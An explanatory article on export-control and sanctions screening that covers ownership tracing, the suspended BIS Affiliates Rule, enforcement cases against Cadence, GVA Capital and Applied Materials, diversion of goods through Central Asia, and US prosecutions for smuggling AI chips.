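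Under Red Flag 29 of the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that knew a party had a listed owner but couldn't determine the percentage owned had to get a licence, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. OFAC's rule has no such requirement, so a firm that can't find the percentage may go ahead, but it is strictly liable if listed ownership turns out to be 50% or more.

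The rule was in force for about six weeks. The White House announced a suspension after trade talks with China, and BIS put it into effect from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. On 9 November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued it through 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the Entity List therefore again has no ownership test, but the test will return in January unless BIS acts again. BIS has not yet considered the public comments on the original rule and says it will do so in future rulemaking.

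Exporters still need to check owners during the suspension. A sale to an unlisted subsidiary still needs a licence if the listed parent is the end user, and OFAC's ownership rule has applied throughout. A firm that built ownership checks in the autumn of 2025 has little reason to switch them off, though it should separate alerts where the law bars the shipment from alerts that only call for questions.

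### Tracing an owner, step by step

Tracing starts with the customer's full legal name and registration number, taken from a company register rather than the order form. The screener can then look up later records by number instead of comparing names.

The next step is to find the company's shareholders, then the shareholders of any that are themselves companies, and so on until the chain reaches people, a listed party or a dead end. Each holding needs a percentage and a date. If the chain is complete, the 50 percent calculation gives a legal answer.

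When ownership records don't name the listed owner, the screener can look for leads in the company's directors, the people who sign its contracts, its registered and delivery addresses, phone numbers, email domains and founding date. None of these proves ownership, but a company founded a few weeks after a sanctions listing, with a director from the listed firm and the same phone number, is worth investigating. A recent founding date alone means little because most new companies are harmless.

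A shared address is weaker evidence of a tie to a listed party when more companies use it. Suppose one company in 5,000 has such a tie. If a customer shares its address with three other companies, the probability that at least one of them has a tie by coincidence is about 0.06 percent. If it shares the address with 4,000 others, as it might at a company formation agent's office, the probability is about 55 percent. A match is therefore worth an alert at the first address but is nearly useless as evidence at the second. Matches on a formation agent's phone number or a free email service's domain are weak evidence for the same reason.

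Graph search software stores companies, people, addresses and phone numbers as points and draws a line between any two that a record connects. It follows the lines outward from the customer and reports any path that ends at a listed party, such as "customer, director, second company, listed shareholder". The reviewer can check each line against the record behind it.

A search through a company's connections needs limits, because a long enough search links almost anyone to a listed party. If each point connects to ten new ones, three steps reach about 1,100 points and four reach about 11,000. A sensible search takes only a few steps and does not pass through points with very many connections, but it puts no limit on ownership links that count towards the 50 percent test.

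A graph also needs entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records describe the same person or company. The software can create a false path between unrelated companies by merging two different directors named Zhang Wei, or miss a real path by failing to match two spellings of one Russian shareholder's name.

### What names and addresses can find

*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) measured how well software can tell whether two companies belong to the same corporate family from the details their records usually contain. The benchmark comes from 6.6 million US federal contract records for fiscal year 2025. Suppliers report their ultimate parent to the government, so the correct answers don't depend on comparing names.

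In the raw data, 86 percent of the suppliers that reported a parent listed themselves as the parent. Gupta removed those entries and some obviously wrong families, which left 13,716 true links between a subsidiary and its parent, in 10,307 corporate families. Gupta then added three false pairs for each true link.

Gupta sorted the true links by how similar the two names were. In 55 percent, the names were identical after cleaning. In 21.5 percent, they differed but shared a distinctive word, not counting terms like "holdings" and "services". In the remaining 23.5 percent, they shared no distinctive word. Blue Aerospace LLC, for instance, belongs to HEICO Corp.

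Gupta tested both stages of a matching system, candidate search and comparison. The 114,230 registered entities formed about 6.5 billion possible pairs. For candidate search, Gupta tried seven methods, including shared words, shared runs of four characters, Soundex, postcode or city, and text embeddings. For the comparison stage, Gupta tried five methods of scoring pairs that were already in the software.

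| Share of true links found | Identical names | One distinctive word shared | No distinctive word shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate search, all seven methods combined | 100% | 91% | 6.8% |
| Best comparison method, given the pair | 100% | 64% | 4.7% |

No single candidate method found more than 3 percent of the links between names that share no word. All seven methods combined produced 13 million candidate pairs but still missed 93 percent of these links. Gupta concludes that the failure begins at candidate search.

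That is right for the links in the last column, but where the names share a word, comparison loses more true links than candidate search does. In the last column, comparison would fail even if it received every pair, because the two records don't show the ownership link. A better candidate search will help there only if it brings in outside evidence, such as a filing that names the subsidiary, and a screener with that filing has little left to compare.

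Most of these links appear to be real. Large US companies list their subsidiaries in annual filings to the securities regulator, and Gupta checked 794 of the no-shared-word links against these lists. The filings confirmed 64 percent of the links, compared with 0.16 percent when Gupta used the filing of a random wrong parent.

Addresses and phone numbers helped little. Only 5.9 percent of the parents had ever won a contract themselves, so the data contained no address for the rest. Among true pairs where both companies had an address and their names shared no distinctive word, 10 percent had the same address. Company registers do record a registered office, so a search that used them might do better. Gupta goes too far in arguing that a holding company often has no place of business to record in any registry.

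Gupta also tried to rebuild whole families from the paired links and got 16.6 percent exactly right. The figure fell to 14.9 percent when the software scored every possible pair instead of a selection, but that difference is too small to be sure of with 181 test families. The likely cause is that one false link merges two families into one. In sanctions screening, the same error would attach a listed owner to every company in an innocent group.

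The benchmark covers only one year of US contractors and links each subsidiary directly to its ultimate parent, skipping the companies in between. It includes no graph search and doesn't test whether a large language model already knows who owns whom. The most important limit is that these companies had told the government who their parent was. A listed party hiding behind a company has strong reason to avoid a shared name or address, so the rates for concealed owners are probably even lower.

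### Where the ownership records stop

The US has largely abandoned the federal register of company owners it was building. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, was meant to expose anonymous shell companies, which have little or no business of their own. From January 2024 it required tens of millions of companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). An interim rule exempted US companies in March 2025. A final rule made the exemption permanent from 14 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), and FinCEN has announced that it will delete what US persons had already reported.

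Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state must still report their owners to the federal government, and they have to report only the non-US ones. If a customer's ownership chain includes a company formed in Delaware, a screener can't expect any federal record of who owns that company.

Exporters lose less in practice than it may seem, because the register was never public. The law allowed only government agencies and, with the customer's consent, banks to use it. Banks lose a source that could have confirmed what a customer told them, and investigators lose one that might have shown, after the fact, who was behind a company.

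Ownership registers can leave out owners who matter for sanctions. The UK's register of people with significant control generally records only holdings above 25 percent. If three listed people each owned 20 percent of a company, their combined 60 percent would be enough to block the company under the US rule, but those shares alone would not require any of them to appear on the register. A screener needs the full list of shareholders to add up these holdings.

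Registers also contain errors and outdated information. Gupta found a moving company recorded as the ultimate parent of 103 waste-management entities. Two official channels for the same US supplier registration gave substantially different parents for 18.5 percent of the 248 companies Gupta could compare, partly because one channel had not yet recorded a sale. In one of the two channels, about a quarter of the subsidiary records had more than one parent because the system added new owners without removing old ones. A screener relying on an undated ownership percentage can therefore flag a company that a listed owner has already sold, or miss one that a listed owner has since bought.

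Listed owners are even harder to find behind a trust, because a trust has no shares to add up under the 50 percent rule and the document that names its beneficiaries is usually private.

### Cadence and the customer with no records

BIS added the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises, to the Entity List on 18 February 2015. It cited the university's use of US parts in the TianHe supercomputers, which BIS believed were used in nuclear explosive activities. Cadence's export control officer emailed staff the same day that sales to the university would need licences.

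Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying Central South CAD Center (CSCC), a customer since 2002, until September 2020. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* counts 56 sales and loans to CSCC, worth about $45.3 million. The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* counts at least 59 exports. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, subject to a judge's approval. It also settled BIS's civil charges and admitted the conduct alleged in them.

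Checking CSCC against the list would have found no match before June 2022, when BIS named it as an alias of the university. Ownership tracing would probably have failed too. In April 2020 a Cadence credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English", that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese, and that two credit bureaus had no entry. The finance team had reviewed CSCC's credit since 2011 without seeing its accounts. It treated the missing information as a credit problem and relied on CSCC's payment history. Cadence exported another $15.6 million of goods after that exchange.

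Cadence's own files would have exposed the link. Its database gave the customer's address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, which does not exist. There is a 54 Deya Road, on the university's campus. A routine check that an address is real would have raised a question without using any list. In June 2019 BIS added two other Deya Road addresses to the university's entry. "Beiya road" and "deya road" are two edits apart and score 0.80, so from then on a system that compared street names within a city might also have raised an alert, 15 months before the sales stopped. (It would have raised one for every other customer on Deya Road as well.)

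The customer contacts were even plainer evidence of CSCC's link to the university. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence admits that its customer data for CSCC listed university professors with university email addresses, that some contracts named the university as the party, and that it delivered equipment to campus addresses different from those on the purchase orders. Comparing contacts' email domains with those of listed organisations, and delivery addresses with those on purchase orders, takes very little computing.

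Some Cadence employees knew that the customer, CSCC, was connected to the university. In May 2015 an employee in China advised colleagues to call the customer CSCC or use the university's name in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Technicians who installed equipment described a military campus. A vice-president wrote in 2017 that CSCC was the design arm of the maker of TianHe, the supercomputer that led to the university's listing. Cadence admitted that some employees in China withheld the connection from compliance staff, and that until 2019 a single export control officer was responsible for the whole compliance programme. In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC, the party with the most reason to answer falsely, for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved.

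Cadence's US lawyers found the red flags in September 2020, after a change in the export rules prompted deeper checks, and stopped the sales. The company then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer, after confirming that Phytium was a legally separate company. BIS did not list Phytium until April 2021, but some of the CSCC contacts in Cadence's database had Phytium email addresses, and one employee called the two "the same customer". Transferring the software and designs broke the rules regardless of Phytium's status, because Cadence had reason to know that the items had already gone to the university without a licence. When a firm stops dealing with a customer, it can search new accounts and contract transfers for that customer's contacts. Here, that search would have found Phytium at once.

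### GVA Capital and the investor behind the trust

On 12 June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital $215,988,868, the legal maximum. Nearly all of the penalty was for dealing with the property of Suleiman Kerimov, whom OFAC had sanctioned on 6 April 2018. These facts are OFAC's findings, and Paul, Weiss' *OFAC Imposes $216 Million Penalty on Silicon Valley Venture Capital Firm* points out that the penalty notice is neither a settlement nor an admission.

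According to OFAC (2025), the chain ran from Kerimov to Heritage Trust in Delaware, which owned Definition Services in the British Virgin Islands, which owned Prosperity Investments in Guernsey. In September 2016, before Kerimov was sanctioned, Prosperity put $20 million into GVA Auto, a Delaware company that GVA Capital had set up to hold shares in an American company.

After Kerimov's 2018 listing, GVA Capital obtained a legal opinion, which concluded that Prosperity was not sanctioned property because no listed party nominally owned half of it. OFAC calls this conclusion incorrect because it found that Kerimov kept an interest in Prosperity through the trust. The lawyers had applied the 50 percent test to the nominal owners, which could not reveal an interest held through a trust. Their opinion did warn that any sale or transfer of the shares must not involve Kerimov, directly or indirectly.

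OFAC found that the firm knew the money was Kerimov's. Its senior managers had visited his estate in France at least twice in 2016 and secured his agreement to invest. They then dealt with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, who passed on instructions from "the Investor". Between December 2018 and 2021 the firm signed one transfer of the stake, tried twice to sell it and prepared to distribute the shares. It sent Gadzhiev the terms of the 2019 sale before making the formal proposal to the trust's representative. At one point in 2021 GVA Auto's investment was worth about $436 million.

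Screening Gadzhiev's name would not have helped at the time, because OFAC listed him only in November 2022. The trust's papers might have shown Kerimov's interest, but the firm didn't need them. If its 2016 investor file had named Kerimov as the person who agreed to the investment, rescreening the file when OFAC listed him in April 2018 would have produced a match. Investor and customer files should therefore record who supplied the money and who gives the instructions, and the screening software should check those fields as well as the account name.

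Both penalties rest heavily on what the firms' own people knew. Such cases may be easier to prove than others, so these two don't show that a firm's files usually identify the listed owner. A bank handling a payment from Definition Services would have seen the name of a British Virgin Islands company and perhaps an address, but would have had no record of a visit to France. OFAC itself learned of the planned share transfer only in April 2021, three years after it sanctioned Kerimov.

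## Tracing goods sent through third countries

Ownership checks can't help when the listed party neither owns the buyer nor appears in the deal. For example, a manufacturer might sell to an independent trading company in a country under no embargo, and that company or one of its customers then sends the goods to a user barred by export rules from receiving them.

Sending goods through a third country, known as transshipment, is often lawful. Diversion is the transfer of controlled goods to a user or country that the rules do not allow. A lawyer quoted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) says diverted goods typically go from the United States to somewhere like Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, and from there to Russia or China. US prosecutors allege that restricted AI chips reached China through Malaysia and Thailand.

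### A sale that passes every list check

Suppose Tolvane Trade, a fictional company in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, orders 40,000 ball bearings from a German factory and says it supplies local repair shops. The factory screens Tolvane and its director and finds no match. A trading company in Dubai pays the invoice, and the banks screen the payer, the payee and the text of the payment message without an alert. The freight forwarder, which arranges the transport, screens the carrier and the consignee, the party named to receive the goods. German customs records an export to Kyrgyzstan.

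Tolvane then sells the bearings to a Russian wholesaler that supplies a drone maker. Kyrgyzstan belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union that includes Russia, so the goods cross into Russia with few checks. In another version, the bearings never reach Bishkek, because the lorry from Europe crosses Russia on the way and someone unloads it there.

Every list check was correct. The drone maker may well be on a list, but it took no part in any transaction the factory, the banks or the forwarder handled. Several parties each hold part of the evidence of diversion.

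| Party | Usually sees | Usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Product, quantity, buyer's stated use | What happens after delivery |
| Freight forwarder | Consignee, route, description of the goods | The payment, the buyer's order history |
| Bank | Payer, payee, amount, a short reference | Product code, route, price per item |
| Customs at export | Product code, value, declared destination | The payment, anything after the border |
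| Customs at the destination | Goods that importers declare | Goods that never arrive |

In the Tolvane sale, the banks see money moving from Dubai to Germany and may have no reason to connect the payment with Kyrgyzstan. A bank that finances a shipment gets more documents, but the FCA found that firms often had only partial information about trade transactions. It also judged their controls for trade sanctions less mature than those for financial sanctions.

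### Checking the deal as well as the names

A screener can start with the product. Customs services classify goods by the Harmonized System, whose six-digit codes are the same in most countries. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), drawn up with the EU, Japan and the UK, contains 50 of these codes for goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. The top tier has four codes for integrated circuits, which Russia cannot readily make and few manufacturers supply. Lower tiers include ordinary goods such as ball bearings, multimeters and digital cameras. Some of the listed goods would need no licence for most other destinations, so a check for tightly controlled technology alone would miss them.

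Most other checks come from official red flags. BIS's standing guidance lists a buyer with little business background, a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, an abnormal shipping route, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Notices that BIS issued with the Treasury and Justice departments in 2022 and 2023 added red flags specific to Russia, such as companies founded after the invasion of Ukraine, payers not named in the end-user documents, and orders that began or rose sharply after 24 February 2022.

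| Check | What would raise a question about Tolvane | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product code against destination | High-priority goods bound for Russia's customs union | Local mines and garages need bearings |
| Company age | Founded in May 2022 | New importers fill gaps left by Russian suppliers |
| Quantity against business | 40,000 bearings, two employees, no warehouse | A wholesaler delivers straight to its customers |
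| Routing | Delivery to a forwarder's depot | Shared loads cost less |
| Payer and consignee | Dubai company pays, Bishkek company receives | Both belong to one group |
| Orders over time | None before the ban, monthly since | The customer used to buy from a distributor in Moscow |

Because each sign has an innocent explanation, a screener has to weigh them together. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 100 sales of high-priority goods to a transit country ends in diversion, and that 60 percent of diverted sales go to recently founded companies, compared with 10 percent of honest ones. If the buyer is a new company, the probability of diversion is then about 6 percent. If an unrelated payer appears in half of diverted sales and 5 percent of honest ones, the two signs together raise the probability to about 38 percent. That justifies holding the shipment and asking questions, but it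 doesn't prove diversion.

The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but some aren't. A company founded in May 2022 can't have ordered anything before the ban, so treating its age and its lack of earlier orders as separate signs counts one fact twice.

For the nine product codes in the top two tiers, BIS recommends asking the customer for written information before the sale and supplies a sample certificate, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*. A certificate records claims that the seller can check later, and a false one is evidence in an investigation. But a diverter will sign it as readily as an honest buyer, so it should not cancel an alert. The seller learns more by asking for information it can verify independently, such as the names of the repair shops or the customs declaration for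 the goods' arrival in Kyrgyzstan.

### What banks and insurers caught

Banks rarely have enough information to judge a single payment this way, but they can spot repeat payments. The wholesale bank in the FCA's review detected controlled goods bound for Russia when an alert on a repeat payment led it to search past transactions, where it found the first payment. The bank rejected and reported the transaction, and added the logistics firm that had obscured the destination to its internal sanctions list.

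The first payment had passed, so the goods may already have gone. But the bank learned from the look-back that its filter had missed a whole type of transaction. An ordinary name check can now catch the logistics firm because it is on the internal list, but this only works until the trade moves to another firm.

In another case from the same review, a retail bank's new client was receiving transfers from intermediaries linked to fuel that the bank suspected was Russian. The payment messages contained no obvious warning, but the bank's monitoring detected a mismatch between the client's declared business and the counterparties' role in regional oil transport. Staff confirmed the concern from public sources, stopped the transactions and told the client to end the activity.

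An insurer accepted contractual assurances when it sold a policy. After the policy ended, the insurer received a claim, found inconsistencies and checked the ship's movements, which led it to suspect that the cargo was Russian oil products. It could not confirm or rule this out, and reported its suspicion. Ship-tracking data were useful because they didn't come from the customer.

The FCA also saw firms compare customers' transactions before and after major sanctions, which is the bank's equivalent of checking order history. Some also searched the free-text fields of payments for high-risk goods. This check is easy to add, but it can find only goods that the payer mentions.

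### Applied Materials and the Korean route

In the next case, the seller set up the third-country route itself. Applied Materials, a California maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, sold ion implanters to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* lists 54 unlicensed shipments to SMIC and two attempted ones between November 2020 and July 2022. The equipment was worth about $126 million.

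On 25 September 2020, BIS wrote to Applied that many shipments to SMIC now needed a licence, and on 18 December it put SMIC on the Entity List. Applied had been preparing for such restrictions since the spring. Its plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, had until then shipped the equipment directly to China. Under the new "dual-build" process, the plant partly built the equipment to SMIC's order and sent it with the remaining parts to a Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested it, then shipped it to SMIC. Some modules were stored in Korea without being modified. The day after the BIS letter, a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea.

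Applied's export system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block by hand when a shipment met a checklist for "substantial transformation". Under this customs concept, enough work in a second country can change a product's origin. The export rules that BIS enforces do not include this concept.

Foreign-made products can be exempt from those rules if they contain little controlled American content, in most cases no more than 25 percent. BIS found that the Korean work had not created a foreign-made product, because production began in Massachusetts for a particular customer and nearly all the parts came from there. The equipment was therefore still of US origin when it left Korea.

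Applied admitted the conduct in a civil settlement in February 2026. BIS describes a mistaken reading of the rules, and Applied was also applying for licences to ship to SMIC directly at the time, which doesn't look like concealment. But Applied had a strong motive to prefer that reading, since losing SMIC's ion implanter business would have cost it $112 million to $150 million a year. The penalty of $252,500,300 is exactly twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. According to BIS (2026), the employees responsible have left, and the company must complete two audits. Supply Chain Dive reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action.

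A monthly report on overrides would have shown staff repeatedly releasing goods to one Entity List company for the same reason, whereas better matching would have made no difference. A firm can require someone outside the trade department to review the legal reasoning the first time an override applies to a listed party, and again when overrides accumulate. Applied had licence applications for SMIC pending at BIS, so it could have asked the agency whether its test was right.

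### Comparing two countries' records

Trade statistics can't identify a suspicious shipment, but they can show which products and routes deserve attention. In principle every international sale appears in the records of two countries, as an export and as an import. Analysts compare these "mirror" records with a simple ratio:

ratio = imports recorded by the destination / exports recorded by the origin

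The ratio is seldom exactly 1, for ordinary reasons. Import values include freight and insurance, while export values don't. Customs officers check imports more closely because they tax them. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Large transit ports also inflate the trade figures of their host countries, which *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) calls the "Rotterdam Effect". A sudden change in the ratio is therefore better evidence of evasion than a low ratio.

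*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares the values that exporters and importers recorded for goods sent from the EU and UK to Russia's neighbours. For example, from 2017 to 2021, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded imports of certain vehicle parts worth 89 to 110 percent of the value that the exporters recorded. In 2022 they recorded 30 percent. Taking 89 percent as normal, about 66 percent of the expected value was missing (1 − 0.30/0.89).

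| Goods | Earlier ratio | Ratio in 2022 | Missing, compared with earlier ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle parts | 0.89 to 1.10 (2017–21) | 0.30 | 66% to 73% |
| Engine parts | 0.95 (2021) | 0.17 | 82% |

According to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, Chinese records show nearly $22 billion of exports to Kyrgyzstan, while Kyrgyz records show $4.8 billion of imports from China. The ratio of imports to exports is about 0.22, not far above the ratio for engine parts. Without ratios from earlier years, the gap could be explained as easily by undervalued imports or goods bound for other countries as by sanctions evasion. There are also doubts about both figures.

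### Russia's neighbours after the invasion

Chupilkin and colleagues also measured whether exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose more than expected. Total exports can grow for many reasons, so they compared exports before and after the sanctions, and at the same time compared sanctioned goods with other goods and these three countries with the rest of the world. An economic boom in Kyrgyzstan would raise its imports of both kinds of goods, and a worldwide rise in demand for laptops would raise sales everywhere. Combining the comparisons removes both effects and leaves the extra growth in sanctioned goods sent to these three countries.

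The difference was about 25 to 45 percent for dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), industrial goods and luxury goods. There was no such difference before March 2022, and the new routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions. Exports of sanctioned goods from the three countries to Russia also rose sharply. Around half of the abnormal exports from the EU and UK never appeared in the destination countries' import records. This missing trade exceeded $2 billion in each of 2022 and 2023. Chupilkin and colleagues infer that Russian buyers took many of the missing goods in transit through Russia.

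Exports may also have risen because Kyrgyz importers who used to buy European goods from distributors in Moscow started buying directly. That would affect sanctioned goods most, but it wouldn't explain why the goods failed to arrive. Importers could be undervaluing goods to save duty, but the practice would have had to spread suddenly in 2022. A check on EU exports to India, which shares no land border with the customs union, found no similar gap.

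Not all the missing trade broke the law. A smaller gap also opened for goods that were not sanctioned, perhaps because many Western firms had left Russia voluntarily and buyers there still wanted their products. The six-digit codes are also too coarse to show whether a given shipment was banned. For instance, the same code covers champagne, which the EU banned, and prosecco, which it did not.

The route through these three countries replaced less than 10 percent of the EU and UK's lost direct sales of sanctioned goods to Russia. Sellers in China, Turkey and other countries that imposed no sanctions replaced much more. For more than 450 product codes, however, the extra exports to the three countries exceeded half of the lost direct sales, and for portable computers they exceeded the entire loss. A firm that sells such products has more reason to check its Central Asian customers than the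 overall figure suggests.

*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) extends the period to 2024 and reaches a more cautious conclusion about re-export. Direct EU exports of high-priority goods to Russia fell by 93 percent compared with the level predicted from other trade. Exports of sanctioned goods to Russia from the countries around the Caspian Sea rose by 63 percent, and Turkey's exports of high-priority goods to Russia roughly quadrupled, using the same kind of comparison.

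To distinguish re-export from new suppliers, Ito tested whether a country that imported more of a product from the EU also exported more of it to Russia. The two were linked, but only weakly. In Kazakhstan, a doubling of imports from the EU went with a rise of about 2.6 percent in exports to Russia. Ito concludes that most of the change came from other suppliers rather than re-export.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Goods that vanish while crossing Russia never appear in Kazakhstan's import or export records, so Ito's test can't detect them. The test also leaves out Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. But Ito's equation has no separate term for the general rise in exports of sanctioned goods to Russia, so even the weak link it finds may partly reflect that rise.

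### What the newer figures show

The European Commission's *European Union, Trade with Kyrgyz Republic* (2024), which covers trade up to 2023, puts EU exports of machinery and transport equipment to Kyrgyzstan at €1.66 billion, or 61 percent of the total. That implies total exports of about €2.7 billion. Trading Economics' *European Union Exports to Kyrgyzstan* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $2.43 billion, a little over €2 billion, with machinery, vehicles and electrical equipment making up about 45 percent. The two sources group goods differently, so the comparison is rough, but exports seem to have fallen, with machinery and equipment making up a smaller share.

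Goods are harder to trace after they reach a third country. GlobalSource Partners' *Kyrgyzstan has yet to convincingly rein in opaque trade flows* argues that large re-exports to Russia go unrecorded because trade within the customs union needs no customs declaration. Researchers also look for Western goods in Russian customs data, but these data exclude trade within the union and are missing from May 2024 onward, according to Björtvedt and Perrotta Berlin (2026).

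The Kyrgyz government disputes the EU's interpretation. In 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan refutes reports of thousand percent surge in imports from Europe*, a ministry attributes the growth to domestic demand, new equipment for mining and energy, and a wider range of consumer imports, and points out that the sums are modest. According to mts.kg's *The volumes of imported machinery and radio equipment in Kyrgyzstan*, the EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, accepted that the volumes were small but said that the machinery and radio equipment at issue were neither made nor used in Kyrgyzstan, and that comparable amounts were going to Russia.

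The ministry's explanation may hold for total trade but not for particular products. A growing mining industry could well need more pumps, but it wouldn't explain imports of a radio component that no local firm uses. In April 2026 the EU banned exports to Kyrgyzstan of computer-controlled machine tools, which make precision parts for weapons, and of telecommunications equipment that matters for drones. *EU imposes “anti-circumvention” sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia* (Thompson, 2026) calls the ban a test case.

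### The cost to honest traders

A Kyrgyz workshop that wants a European machine tool for civilian work can no longer buy one, no matter what it can prove about its business. Other firms face delays, extra paperwork and banks that refuse their payments. Suppose EU sales of a product to a transit country triple from 100 shipments a year to 300, and half of the extra 200 are diverted. A bank that refuses payment for all 300 stops 100 diverted shipments and 200 legitimate ones.

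The EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and extended the restrictions that June to goods that build industrial capacity. Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan are landlocked, and Chupilkin and colleagues note that few land routes between Europe and Asia avoid both Russia and Iran. Honest importers in these countries may therefore pay more for a longer journey because other traders diverted goods to Russia.

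The best argument for accepting these costs is that the exporter's check may be the last one. Once goods are inside the customs union, later declarations are unlikely to reveal that they have gone to Russia. BIS says that goods covered by the top nine codes have turned up in Russian missiles and drones in Ukraine. The EU's limits on the transit of dual-use goods also had some effect. The missing trade in those goods then fell relative to other goods, though it did not stop.

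The case for delaying orders is much stronger for some products than for others. Delaying an honest order for advanced chips can be worthwhile because Russia has few other places to get them. Delaying ordinary bearings does less good if a buyer in Russia can get them from a supplier in a country without sanctions. It makes sense to hold every order for top-tier goods going to a transit country until the buyer explains the use, and to question orders for lower-tier goods only when several red flags appear together. Sellers can also reduce the burden on honest buyers by telling them in advance which documents will clear an order, and by keeping those documents so regular customers don't have to prove their business each time.

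## How restricted AI chips got past the checks in the US cases

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, and servers that contain them, to China. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia, and AI developers use them to train and run models. The licence requirement depends on the chip and the destination, so it applies even if the buyer is not on any restricted-party list.

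The Justice Department announced six criminal cases of this kind between August 2025 and October 2026. Nothing in the prosecutors' allegations suggests that any buyer was a listed party at the time. The cases have reached different stages. A criminal complaint sets out investigators' accusations for a judge, while an indictment means that a grand jury (a panel of citizens) has found enough evidence to bring charges. Neither is a finding of guilt. At least two men and one company have pleaded guilty, but their pleas don't prove the allegations against anyone else.

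### Two small exporters

ALX Solutions opened in El Monte, California, shortly after the licence rule took effect. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, investigators allege that Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang used the company to export tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China between October 2022 and July 2025. At least 21 shipments allegedly went to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The label on one of these shipments, in December 2024, allegedly misstated which export rules applied to the GPUs inside.

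The complaint does not accuse any supplier, carrier or bank of letting the goods through without proper checks, and it is unclear whether any of them questioned the shipments. A forwarder could see that the consignee was Malaysian, and ALX's bank could see who was paying. Investigators say the companies that supposedly received the goods never paid ALX, and that payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. They found the mismatch by comparing export records, business records and company websites. They then searched the office and seized phones, on which they say they found messages about reaching China through Malaysia.

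BIS's red flags would have covered most of this, and the Tampa case had an even plainer one in the buyer's name. Prosecutors allege that four people used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a property deal, to buy GPUs for China between September 2023 and November 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, as the company's owners. According to the indictment, they also placed orders through a second US company (Fortune, 2025).

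The group allegedly drew up fake contracts and lied about the destination. Prosecutors say that 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips reached China through Malaysia and Thailand in two exports between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, the first containing ten supercomputers with the newer H100 chip and the second containing 50 H200 chips.

A sale between two American companies doesn't by itself need an export licence, so the main safeguard is the seller's judgement. Here the alleged supplier, Brian Raymond, is one of the four defendants. Whoever sold the chips to him presumably saw an Alabama electronics company, an ordinary customer for GPUs. The odd name appeared in the next sale, where the only seller who saw it was allegedly part of the scheme.

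In Fox 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, the US attorney, Greg Kehoe, asks what a Tampa realty company was doing sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. A freight forwarder could have asked the same question, since comparing a customer's line of business with its cargo takes little effort. But this check catches only smugglers whose company name doesn't fit the cargo. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first drew investigators to the realty company, Janford.

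### New labels on the boxes

Some facts in the Texas investigation known as Operation Gatekeeper have been admitted and others are only alleged, but news reports often mix the two. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Court documents describe exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and others falsified the shipping papers, misstating the goods and their recipients. The chips went to China, Hong Kong and other destinations, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

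A US attorney quoted in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets. Dennis reports that the company bought from a supplier in North Carolina and labelled the exports as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". A supplier that asked about Hao Global's accounts, premises or past customers before selling would have had reason to stop the sale.

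The case is best known for relabelling, which is alleged in a separate complaint against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. Investigators allege that other people obtained the GPUs through straw purchasers, who pose as the real customer while buying for someone else. These buyers allegedly told sellers that the goods were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. Workers at several US warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels bearing the name "SANDKYAN", which belongs to no real company, and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

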